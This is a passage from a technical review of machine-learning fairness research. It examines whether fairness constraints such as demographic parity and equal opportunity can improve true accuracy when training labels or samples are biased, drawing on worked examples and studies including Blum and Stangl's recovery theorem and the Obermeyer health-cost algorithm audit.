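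They measured fairness as B's acceptance rate divided by A's, so 1 means parity. They measured accuracy as an average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most members of the class and is usually right when it assigns someone to the class. They repeated each experiment on ten simulated datasets, or ten random splits of the COMPAS data, and scored every classifier against both the biased and the true labels.

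The fairer classifiers sometimes lost accuracy when measured against the biased labels, which is the familiar pattern. They were more accurate than the standard classifier when measured against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the label bias increased. This held for both the synthetic data and a version of COMPAS from which cases had been removed until the true labels satisfied "we're all equal".

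The synthetic data satisfy a stronger assumption than "we're all equal". Wick and colleagues made both the features and the true labels independent of group, so the most accurate classifier can also satisfy parity. They correctly argue that if a classifier's acceptance rates differ between equal groups, at least one rate must be wrong, which leaves room for improvement. But as the earlier example with equal base rates showed, closing the gap can still lower the best possible accuracy. The COMPAS version equalizes only the labels, so its results are somewhat stronger evidence.

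The most informative test used COMPAS data that violated the assumption that the true labels satisfy demographic parity. Wick and colleagues left the difference in reoffending rates in place and treated it as real. With little label bias, the fairness methods made predictions less accurate, even against the true labels. Once the researchers had increased the bias enough, the same methods improved accuracy.

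The same pattern appears in the lender example, where the groups are also unequal. Demographic parity raises the lender's true error from 19.5% to 27.5% as long as the standard classifier accepts the stronger applicants in B. Once η passes 0.375, the standard classifier rejects everyone in B and its true error rises to 31.5%. At η = 0.4, a lender that trains on the biased records under demographic parity still has a true error of 27.5%, so parity lowers the error even though it is the wrong rule for these groups.

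### Whether the conclusion is built in

An obvious objection is that these experiments assume what they set out to show, because if the truth is assumed to be fair, pushing a classifier towards fairness should bring it closer to the truth. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their idea seems to "beg the question" when put so generally. They reply that a fair classifier need not be accurate, since one that guesses at random is also fair. Their assumption therefore makes it possible for fairness to improve accuracy but does not guarantee it.

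This reply is right that the assumption does not determine how large the gain is, or whether a particular training method achieves it. But the assumption largely determines the direction of the effect, because the simulated bias pushes labels away from parity and the fairness methods push predictions back. The test on unequal COMPAS data avoids this objection, because the assumed truth was unfair by the measure in use and enforcing fairness still improved accuracy when label bias was large.

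Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were divided on the paper by Wick and colleagues. One found the argument very compelling. Another complained that all the experiments used synthetic data and considered it a critical limitation that the paper assumes the unlabelled data are fair. None of the three reviewers mentioned COMPAS, so Wick and colleagues may have added that experiment in response to the reviews.

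The reviewer who wrote the most detailed review worried that Wick and colleagues were attacking a straw man. Fairness researchers, the reviewer argued, typically assume either that the labels are correct and fair, so a perfect classifier is fair too, or that the labels are biased, so fairness trades off against accuracy on biased data. The reviewer thought that prominent papers kept these two settings apart. The submission had also failed to credit an earlier paper by Fish, Kun and Lelkes that simulated label bias in much the same way, though the published version does credit it. After reading the response from Wick and colleagues, the reviewer accepted that confusion about label bias might be more common than the review had suggested, and changed the score.

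Even with correct labels, a lender using imperfect features can lose accuracy under any of the three fairness rules, so the reviewer's division is too simple in this respect.

### Ideal data always exist

Dutta and colleagues consider a group B that is less separable than group A, so that equal opportunity reduces accuracy on the given data. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for any such B, there are "ideal" distributions of the features under which the fair classifier is also the most accurate one. These distributions also make B as separable as A.

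The theorem replaces P₀ and P₁, the distributions of the features among B's negatives and positives, with

P̃₀(x) ∝ P₀(x)^(1−w) · P₁(x)^w and P̃₁(x) ∝ P₀(x)^(1−v) · P₁(x)^v

where w and v can be any real numbers, and ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled to sum to 1. In their exam example, where B's scores have means of 1 and 4 and A's have means of 0 and 4, this formula simply moves B's means to 1 + 3w and 1 + 3v. With w = −1/3 and v = 1 they become 0 and 4, the same as A's. B's fair threshold of 2, which causes a 9.1% error rate on the given data, is now the best possible threshold and has an error rate of 2.3%.

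The theorem is correct, but it is not evidence that the ideal distributions are the real ones. The same formula can make a plainly unfair threshold optimal. With w = 2/3 and v = 2, B's means become 3 and 7. The best threshold is then 5, B's classes are again as separable as A's, and the classifier misses 2.3% of positives in each group. On the given data, a threshold of 5 would refuse 84% of the people in B who have positive labels. Someone defending that threshold could also say that it is fair and accurate on ideal data.

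Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal distributions are not unique, and suggest choosing ones close to the given data. That would rule out the threshold of 5, which is already unfair on the given data, but the closest distributions are not necessarily the true ones. Among normal distributions with the same spread, the closest pair that makes a threshold of 2 optimal has means of 0.5 and 3.5. With that pair, the threshold misses 6.7% of B's positives and 2.3% of A's, so it is no longer fair. The data alone therefore don't lead to an ideal world in which B matches A; one has to assume the match. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, where they describe an "implicit assumption" that both groups are really as separable as the better-measured group appears to be.

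Unlike Wick and colleagues, who treat the labels as biased, Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and the features are distorted. A school that lowers B's threshold to 2 will therefore make more mistakes about its actual applicants, because the higher accuracy on ideal data applies to applicants with different scores. When the labels are biased, the fair classifier can be right more often about the people it judges.

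### What biased data can show

If any ideal world is possible, choosing one looks arbitrary, but less so once someone specifies how the bias arose. In *How to be Fair?*, Favier and Calders summarize a study that does this, which they published with Pinxteren and Meyer in 2023. They start with a fair population and toss a weighted coin for each person, with odds that depend only on the person's group and true label. A person who loses the toss has their label changed under label bias, or is removed from the data under selection bias.

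Favier and Calders consider two meanings of a fair population. In one, the groups have equal base rates, which is the "we're all equal" assumption as defined above. In the other, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in either group. (They call this second meaning "we're all equal.") Combining two kinds of bias with these two kinds of fairness gives four cases. In three of them, the biased data must satisfy strict conditions, so an analyst can sometimes rule out a proposed explanation.

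Suppose the lender's recorded base rates are 67.5% in A and 45% in B, and a critic believes that both true rates are 67.5% and that officers caused the whole gap by marking repayers in B as bad risks. Then η must be 1 − 45/67.5, or one third. If the officers ignored the applicants' features when they did this, s′(x) in B can never exceed two thirds. A recorded repayment rate of 80% among the stronger applicants in B would then show that the critic's explanation is wrong.

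The exception is selection bias in a population with equal base rates. This bias cannot be detected from how the recorded labels depend on features and group. Favier and Calders also prove that in this case the correct predictions never satisfy demographic parity on the biased data, so a method that enforces parity on that data cannot recover them.

In a simple example, groups A and B each have 100 people, half of them positive, and the features reveal the label. If half of B's positives are missing from the data, 25 positives and 50 negatives remain in B. The perfect classifier then accepts 50% of A but only 33% of B in these data, which looks unfair. To equalize the rates without changing A's, a classifier would also have to accept a quarter of B's negatives. In the full population, that classifier would accept 62.5% of B and 50% of A.

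Wick and colleagues had seen this overcorrection in their second experiment. They kept label bias at 20% and made positive cases in the training data less and less likely to belong to group B, while leaving the test data free of selection bias. The standard classifier became unfair to B, while the two methods that enforce parity using the training data, the penalty and reweighing, became unfair to A. All three lost accuracy as selection bias grew, whether accuracy was measured against the true or the biased labels. The penalty on unlabelled data kept the ratio of acceptance rates close to 1 at every level of selection bias and was more accurate than the standard classifier on both measures.

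That method succeeded because its unlabelled people came from a population without selection bias. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that it was not obvious how to find such people in practice. A lender has the features of everyone who applied, including those it refused and whose repayment it never observed, but it knows nothing about people who were discouraged from applying.

Favier and Calders consider the coin toss the least realistic part of their model, because real bias often depends on features. An employer may reject a person with a foreign-sounding name more often than someone from the same country with a common name, and police who heavily patrol black neighbourhoods collect more data on the residents than on black people elsewhere.

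They also argue that the ethical reading of the trade-off contradicts itself, because anyone who wants to make a classifier fairer must believe that the data are biased and so should not trust accuracy measured on those data. This holds for people who intervene because they believe the data are biased. But a college might accept that its records are accurate and still want to admit more students from a group with worse schools. Its classifier would then really become less accurate, and the college might think the loss worthwhile.

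### Data with two sets of labels

A few datasets contain both a biased label and a better one, so researchers can test the claim without simulating the true labels. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one such dataset in a comparison of ten fairness methods. It describes 856 students and comes from earlier work by Lenders and Calders, who showed people some of each student's features and asked them to predict whether the student would succeed. These predictions are the biased labels, and the students' actual results are the less biased ones.

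Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on the guesses and applied each fairness method at a range of strengths, averaging over five random splits of the data. They considered fairness by sex and by parents' education. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when they scored the classifiers against further guesses, but with higher accuracy when they scored the same classifiers against actual results. Methods that looked better when scored against guesses did worse against actual results, so a lender or school that picked its method using biased labels might pick one of the worst.

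This is better evidence than a simulation, because nobody designed the students' results to be equal across groups, but it is only one small dataset. Defrance and colleagues expect that some bias remains in the actual results, and note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare. The guesses also came from participants in an experiment, whose prejudices may be stronger or weaker than those of teachers or loan officers.

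Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to construct the missing labels from real data. They define a fair world as one in which group membership has no causal effect on the outcome, whether directly or through features such as debt. They approximate this world by drawing a causal diagram and adjusting every variable that group membership affects. One of their two methods gives each person in the disadvantaged group the value held by someone of the same rank in the other group. For example, a black applicant with more debt than 70% of black applicants would be assigned the debt of a white applicant with more debt than 70% of white applicants.

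Leininger and colleagues first tested this on 25 simulated datasets, where they knew what the data would look like in a fair world. As the fairness penalty increased, models trained on the unfair data did worse on unfair test data and better on data from the fair world. Their performance also improved on test data produced by the two adjustment methods. The researchers then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white and 48.6% of black applicants. A stronger fairness penalty slightly reduced performance on the original data and slightly improved it on the adjusted data.

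They also trained models directly on the adjusted data, without a penalty. The gap in acceptance rates fell from about 19 points to about 1. Performance barely changed, from 0.716 on the original data to 0.712 and 0.713 with the two methods. Each figure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen refused one.

Leininger and colleagues adjusted the mortgage test data in the same way as the training data, so they scored the models against data that their own method had produced. The results therefore do not show that the fairer models make better predictions about real applicants. They use the upward trend as a check that the adjustment has worked. The original label also records the lender's decision, not whether the applicant repaid. The method depends on a correct causal diagram, as they acknowledge, and on the judgement that every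 effect of race on the outcome is unjust. It gives people who share that judgement a consistent way to build and test a model, but the results are no reason for others to accept the judgement.

### Health costs and health needs

A well-known case of a biased label in use comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. This care is meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient will cost. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs and medical records.

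The algorithm had little wrong with it as a predictor of cost, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The hospital system spends $1,801 less a year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap, including practical barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination.

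Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the health gap between black and white patients. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Judged by need, selection became both more accurate and fairer, because every swap brought in a sicker patient. But the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not available to any algorithm in advance.

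The second set shows the effect of changing the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data, excluding race, and tested them on a held-out third of the sample. The group selected was 14.1% black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% black when it predicted active chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, confuse the two sets when they write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%. The new label produced a large gain, but a much smaller one than they report.

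A hospital that tested the two new models on costs would have wrongly preferred the cost model. The patients it selected accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those selected by the conditions model. The models differed much less in identifying patients with other outcomes. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that this reduced the bias by 84%.

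Nobody imposed a fairness rule in this case, and demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so selecting both groups at the same rate would have reduced black patients' share of those selected. Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. The cost label hid part of this real difference, whereas the bias simulated by Wick and colleagues created a false difference between groups.

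## When a fairness constraint corrects biased training data

In the lender's example, equal opportunity undid the loan officers' mislabelling, even though the lender checked the rule on the officers' own records. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved general conditions under which this kind of recovery happens. In their setting, even a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy on the true population has a reason to adopt a fairness rule if it leads to a better classifier.

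### How the data become biased

The Bayes-optimal classifier, h*, may use a different rule in each group. Blum and Stangl assume that h* accepts the same share p of each group. They also assume that a person's true label disagrees with h* with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. So s(x) is 1 − η for everyone h* accepts and η for everyone it rejects, and the two groups have equal base rates. η measures how unpredictable true outcomes are, not how many records are wrong.

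The training data describe A correctly but distort B in two steps. First, each positive member of B stays in the data with probability β₊ and each negative member with probability β₋. If these probabilities differ, the data have under-representation bias. Second, a share ν of the remaining positives get negative labels (the loan officers' example called this mislabelling rate η). In hiring, strong candidates from B might be missing because they had other options, or a manager might have marked down their résumés. Both steps depend only on a person's group and label, not on their features.

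In Blum and Stangl's example, η is 1/3, h* accepts half of each group, and only one in three of B's positives stays in the data. With 900 people in each group, B changes as follows:

| Members of B | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by h*, full population | 300 | 150 | 0.67 |
| Accepted by h*, training data | 100 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Refused by h*, full population | 150 | 300 | 0.33 |
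| Refused by h*, training data | 50 | 300 | 0.14 |

Negatives now outnumber positives everywhere in B, so ERM refuses the whole group. Its true error in B rises from 33.3% to 50%. Equal opportunity changes which classifiers are available:

| Classifier | Equal opportunity? | Error on training data | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h* in both groups | Yes | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| h* in A, refuse all of B | No | 30.0% | 41.7% |
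| Refuse everyone | Yes | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Accept everyone | Yes | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Refusing all of B avoids 50 errors on the training data, because it corrects 150 errors on negatives and introduces 100 on positives. But the constraint requires a classifier that accepts none of B's positives to accept none of A's either. Refusing everyone in A adds 150 errors, which outweighs the 50 avoided in B. If A had only 300 members, refusing them all would add 50 errors, and refusing everyone would produce as many errors as h*. The constraint therefore restores h* as long as B is less than three quarters of the population. The lender's measured error would rise by 3.3 points, while its true error would fall by 8.3 points.

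### The recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl's Theorem 4.1 covers any mix of missing and mislabelled data. Among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, h* has the fewest errors on those data if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality concerns the people h* accepts. In A, a share 1 − η of them are positive and a share η are negative, so accepting them gains a net 1 − 2η correct decisions per person. The factor 1 − r weights this by A's size. In B, the remaining positives make up (1 − η)β₊. A share ν of these have the wrong label and count against accepting, which leaves a net (1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν). The last term, ηβ₋, is the remaining true negatives. If the square bracket is negative, ERM would refuse these members of B. When the inequality holds, A's gain outweighs B's apparent loss, so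 refusing everyone in both groups would add errors.

The second inequality makes the same comparison for the people h* refuses, and rules out accepting everyone. It can fail when the missing examples are B's negatives. It always holds in the example, where the first inequality reduces to (1 − r)/3 − r/9 > 0, or r < 3/4.

The proof has four steps:

1. h* satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. The positives that remain in B are a random sample of all its positives, so h* accepts the same share of them as before (300 of 450 in the full population, 100 of 150 in the training data).
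2. Some fair classifiers depart from h* in both directions within a group, refusing people h* accepts and accepting people it refuses. Reversing both departures in the right proportion keeps the acceptance rate among positives constant and removes errors.
3. The remaining candidates depart from h* in one direction only, and equal opportunity makes the departure the same size in both groups.
4. Error on the biased data changes in a straight line as the departure grows, so the minimum lies at one end of the line. The ends are h*, refusing everyone and accepting everyone, and the two inequalities exclude the last two.

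Recovery is possible even when the bias is extreme. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold no matter how many people are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain. If B is up to a third of the population, η must be below 1/4.

But ERM often finds h* without the constraint, which improves accuracy only when ERM alone would fail. When positives are missing but no labels are wrong, ERM fails only if (1 − η)β₊ is less than η. At η = 1/3, more than half of B's positives would have to be missing, and at η = 0.1, more than eight ninths. If the features completely determine the label, missing positives never cause ERM to fail, because no negatives share the positives' features and could outnumber them. With mislabelling alone, ERM fails once ν exceeds 25% at η = 1/3, or 44% at η = 0.1.

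### Equal opportunity against other remedies

Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with equalized odds, demographic parity and reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. The table shows which remedies recover h*. Its first three rows follow their results, but the last row differs from their result on mislabelling.

| Remedy | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
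|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the theorem's conditions | Yes, under the theorem's conditions | Yes, under the theorem's conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under the same conditions | Not in general |

Equalized odds still works when data are missing at random within each label, because the losses leave the true and false positive rates unchanged. But mislabelling distorts the false positive rate. Suppose the features reveal the true label, B has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and someone records 25 of the positives as negative. h* correctly accepts all 100 positives, including the 25 who are now among the 125 people recorded as negative. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be 20% in B and zero in A, so equalized odds rules it out.

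Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from the training data, even if η is zero. Blum and Stangl show this with the case described earlier, in which half of B's positives are missing. ERM without the constraint would find the perfect classifier in that case, but demographic parity excludes it.

They also call parity inadequate against mislabelling, but this doesn't follow from their model. Mislabelling changes nobody's features, so h* still accepts a share p of each group and satisfies parity on the biased data. Favier and Calders use the same reasoning to explain why methods that enforce parity did well against label bias in the simulations by Wick and colleagues. Repeating the steps of the proof with parity gives the same condition as for equal opportunity when nobody is missing:

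1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

Reweighting assumes that the base rates are equal. It gives each recorded positive in B extra weight until positives make up the same share of B as of A. If positives are missing at random, this exactly restores the true proportions. Reweighting also corrects for mislabelling in Blum and Stangl's model, but it can fail when the data have both kinds of bias.

In their counterexample, the features reveal the true label, and B has 200 positives and 600 negatives. The bias removes two thirds of the negatives and mislabels half of the positives as negative. This leaves 100 recorded positives among 400 people, or 25%, the same share as in A. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half of the people h* accepts are now recorded as negatives. If the bias instead mislabels 110 positives and leaves only 160 true negatives, the share of recorded positives is still 25%,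 but ERM rejects everyone in B. Equal opportunity recovers h* in both cases.

Reweighting is also less reliable against mislabelling than the table suggests. Favier and Calders show that a standard version of it exactly reverses selection bias, so using it assumes that people are missing from the data. If the real problem is mislabelling, the cut-off ends up in the wrong place. For example, with a base rate of 20% and half of B's positives mislabelled, reweighting makes ERM accept people in B only if s(x) is at least 0.62, when the cut-off should be 0.5. This does no harm in Blum and Stangl's population, where s(x) is either η or 1 − η and nobody falls between 0.5 and 0.62, but in most real populations some people would.

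Favier and Calders also tested several methods on simulated data with equal base rates. A method that enforces fairness during training did best against label bias but did poorly against selection bias. Reweighting did worse than expected, even against selection bias. They could not explain this, but they suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights.

### Bias that preserves the ranking

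Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found a more general way to prove the theorem. They looked at what the bias does to s(x) in group B. If c = β₋/β₊, the probability of a positive record becomes

s′(x) = (1 − ν) · s(x) / [(1 − c) · s(x) + c]

This function always increases with s(x), so the bias changes everyone's score but not their order. The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity applies a threshold in each group, whether the data are biased or not, and the bias only moves the thresholds. In Blum and Stangl's population, every threshold between η and 1 − η gives the same decisions as h*. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two inequalities are necessary and sufficient for both thresholds to fall in this range. Blum and Stangl had already remarked that their conditions were tight.

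Without the gap, recovery is only partial. Suppose s(x) is uniform on [0, 1] in both groups, B is 30% of the population, and a third of B's positives remain in the data. ERM sets the threshold at 0.5 in A and 0.75 in B, which raises the true error 1.9 percentage points above h*'s. Equal opportunity requires a common threshold, and the one with the fewest errors on the biased data is about 0.56, which raises the true error by only 0.3 points. The constraint removes most of the added error, but some applicants in A who deserved a loan are now denied one.

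Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem in three directions. The first allows the probability that a label disagrees with h* to vary from person to person, up to some maximum below one half. The inequalities stay the same, with that maximum in place of η. They state that h* satisfies equal opportunity in this setting because it accepts equal shares of two groups with equal base rates, but this inference can fail when the noise is uneven. For example, if half of A has s(x) = 0.9 and half has 0.1, while half of B has 0.8 and half has 0.2, then both base rates are 50% and h* accepts half of each group, but it accepts 90% of A's positives and 80% of B's. The extension must therefore also assume that h* satisfies equal opportunity.

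The second direction is demographic parity. Let s′₊ be the recorded probability of a positive label for members of B whom h* accepts, and s′₋ the same for those it refuses. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for parity to recover h* are then equivalent to

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(2s′₊ − 1) > 0 and (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(1 − 2s′₋) > 0

This seems to contradict Blum and Stangl's example, where the conditions hold for any r below 1. The results differ because the formulas weight B's members by their numbers in the full population, whereas Blum and Stangl measure parity on the depleted data. A lender could use full-population weights if it had a complete list of applicants without their outcomes, like the unlabelled data that Wick and colleagues used.

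The third direction drops the assumption that the lender is free to choose any classifier. If the groups have equal base rates, equal opportunity recovers the best model in an arbitrary family when that model is fair and robust. The model is fair if it satisfies equal opportunity on the true population, and robust to degree ε if it stays the best under every order-preserving distortion of s(x) up to size ε.

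This result covers many more kinds of model but tolerates much less bias. At ε = 0.05, B's positives must remain in the data at a rate within 5% of the rate for its negatives. It tolerates more mislabelling. If nobody is missing, ν can be as high as ε/r, which is 25% when B is a fifth of the population. Robustness alone would protect an unconstrained model only up to 5%.

### How much data recovery takes

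All these theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with finite samples. They used three features, a minority of 20% and η = 0.4, and deleted varying shares of B's positives from the training data. (They leave a term out of the theorem's condition, but these settings satisfy the correct version.) Their constraint was equalized odds, which should recover h* when positives are missing. They then measured how often the constrained model agreed with h* on unbiased test cases, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of bias:

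| Training cases | Agreement with h* |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 cases and 90% of B's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with h* on only about 64% of B. With 3,000 cases, the unconstrained model was closer to h* whenever 20% or fewer of the positives were missing. The constraint helped at almost every level of bias only with 30,000 cases, even though the model had just seven parameters. Akpinar and colleagues expect more complex models to need even more data. Setting a separate threshold for each group after training, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, gave similar results.

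The poor results under light bias make sense. At η = 0.4, a classifier that minimizes errors needs no correction until a third of B's positives are missing, although the logistic regression that Akpinar and colleagues used minimizes a smoother loss and can drift earlier. With less bias than that, the constraint has little to correct, but applying it still requires estimating acceptance rates from small groups, which adds random error. An organization with a few thousand records and mild bias could easily make its model worse by applying the constraint.

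Akpinar and colleagues also found that equalized odds could not recover h* under label bias. Blum and Stangl had already proved that equalized odds is inadequate against mislabelling, so this result is little evidence about equal opportunity, which is a different constraint.

*FairSelect* (2026) reports that only a minority of runs with a single fairness method improved fairness on a real clinical task, and that many had no effect or widened the gaps between subgroups.

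### Unequal base rates

Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption with the example of crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when h* accepts different shares of groups A and B. They kept the share of B that h* accepts at 50%, varied the share of A, and deleted 40% of B's positive examples. When the shares were equal, the constrained model recovered h*. When h* accepted 80% of A, the constrained model agreed with h* on only 42.3% of B, less than the 50% agreement that rejecting everyone in B would have given.

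The constraint fails here because h* is unfair by this measure. With η = 0.4, it accepts 60% of the positives in B but 86% of those in A. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that under equalized odds, the gap in acceptance rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. The noise brings the base rates close together, at 56% and 50%, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can have a gap in acceptance rates of at most 6 points, while the gap for h* is 30 points.

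The harm depends on η as well as on the base rates. If η is 0.1 and h* accepts 50% of A and 40% of B, it accepts 90% of the positives in A and 86% of those in B, so a rule that tolerates a small gap would allow h*. Recovery doesn't require equal base rates, only that h* satisfies the rule on the true population. The lender's groups have unequal base rates, and equal opportunity still corrected the loan officers' bias. But a lender can't check from biased data alone whether h* satisfies the rule on the true population.

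### Bias that depends on features

The theorem also assumes that the positives missing from B are a random sample of its positives. This fails if, for example, the best candidates are the ones who go elsewhere. Take the 900 people in each group again, with η = 1/3, and change only who is missing from B:

| Missing from B | True error of ERM | True error under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all positives | 41.7% | 33.3% |
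| Two thirds of the positives h* accepts | 41.7% | 36.7% |
| Two thirds of everyone h* accepts | 33.3% | 36.7% |

In the second row, 100 positives remain among the people in B whom h* accepts, and all 150 remain among those it refuses. h* therefore seems to accept only 40% of B's positives, compared with 66.7% of A's. The best classifier that satisfies the constraint on these data refuses 40% of the people in A whom h* would accept, but it makes the right decisions in B and is still better than a classifier that refuses everyone in B.

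In the third row, people are missing because of their features, regardless of their label. The share of positives among those who remain is still 0.67, so ERM finds h* without a fairness constraint. The true positive rates that equal opportunity compares are again 40% and 66.7%, and enforcing it rejects the same people in A, but this time it makes a good classifier worse. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states the general principle that a Bayes-optimal model learned from selected data remains optimal in the full population if selection is independent of the label given the model's features. The model's average performance in each group can still differ between the selected and full populations, so fairness measured on the selected data can mislead.

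Severe enough bias can also reverse the ranking. If only 30 of the 300 positives accepted by h* remained in B, the weaker applicants would look better than the stronger ones, and no threshold on the recorded probabilities could select the right people.

Lenders face a version of this problem because they see whether people repay only for the loans they make. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that each group's measured acceptance rate among positives is its true rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the errors in its labels. Equal opportunity, which equalizes the measured rates, therefore equalizes the true rates only if this factor is the same in both groups. It is the same in Blum and Stangl's model because mislabelling is random among the positives.

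An organization that knows how the bias arose could model it directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this for photographs of faces, using labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. Errors in these labels were correlated with smiling, high cheekbones and blurry pictures. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score by about 10%, and modelling the bias achieved part of that gain without the cleaned labels. This approach can handle bias that depends on features, but the user has to specify the mechanism, whereas equal opportunity needs no estimate of β₊, β₋ or ν.

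### Classifiers that cannot see the group

Blum and Stangl allow the classifier to use group membership, or assume that it can infer the group from other features. Many organizations may not use group membership, and their other features may reveal little about it. In the extreme case, the features carry no information about the group and the same rule is best for both groups. ERM then cannot refuse everyone in B without also refusing everyone in A. It accepts the people h* accepts if recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among them, counting both groups together. This condition is the theorem's first inequality. In this case, withholding group membership from the classifier has the same effect as the constraint. If the inequality fails, ERM refuses everyone, so bias against B also harms A.

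In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found signs of both effects in real data. They trained models without the group attribute on seven datasets, changed the labels of some of B's positives in the training data, and tested on unaltered data. For three of the datasets, the table gives the difference between the groups' acceptance rates among positives, in percentage points. The last column shows how well the group can be predicted from the features, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

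| Dataset | No labels changed | 20% of B's positives changed | All changed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 9 | 48 | 0.998 |
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 55 | 0.935 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.682 |

When the features nearly identified group membership, the harm fell mostly on group B and the gap grew large. In the employment data, the gap barely widened, partly because the acceptance rate among positives in group A also fell.

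Deleting members of B regardless of their label had little effect on most datasets. This fits the theorem, since removing positives and negatives at the same rate leaves s(x) unchanged. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise found that random undersampling had no effect on fairness or performance, except in degenerate cases.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared training on all of B's data with training on none of it. When 20% of B's positives were mislabeled, leaving B out produced a smaller average gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Blum and Stangl similarly note that if A's best rule is also best for B, one can learn it from A's data alone, so the bias in B's data no longer matters. Ceccon and colleagues did not impose equal opportunity on any of their models, so their experiments measure the damage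 from biased labels but not how much of it the constraint would repair.

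## When the groups' shares in training differ from their shares in use

Deleting members of group B at random, whatever their label, did little damage on most of the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues tested. Such a deletion changes only B's share of the data. It produces a subpopulation shift, in which the groups' shares of the training data differ from their shares of the population where the model is used, but the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, a lender might train a model on applicants from a city where 10% belong to B, then open branches in a city where half do. Below, r′ is B's share of the training data and r is its share of the population where the lender uses the model.

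If a model can treat the groups separately, a change in their shares does not change the best rule, because s(x) is a probability within a group and does not depend on the group's share. The shares matter when one model has to compromise between the groups. This happens when the model has no access to group membership, is too simple to fit each group well, or has too little training data to learn about each group separately.

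Suppose the lender cannot see the group, and one type of applicant is equally common in both groups but repays with probability 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. If B's share of the population is r, applicants of this type repay with probability 0.6 − 0.3r overall, so the lender should accept them only if B is at most a third of the population. In the first city the probability is 0.57, so the lender should accept them. In the second it is 0.45, so the lender should reject them. The conflict disappears if this type of applicant repays equally often in both groups. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro prove this for two standard losses in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020). They show that, with unlimited data, the weight on each group makes no difference if the label is independent of the group given the features.

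### Average loss in each group

Let R_A(h) and R_B(h) be the average loss of classifier h in the two groups. If the loss counts errors, these are the groups' error rates. The overall loss in use is

(1 − r) · R_A(h) + r · R_B(h)

and training minimizes the same expression with r′ in place of r.

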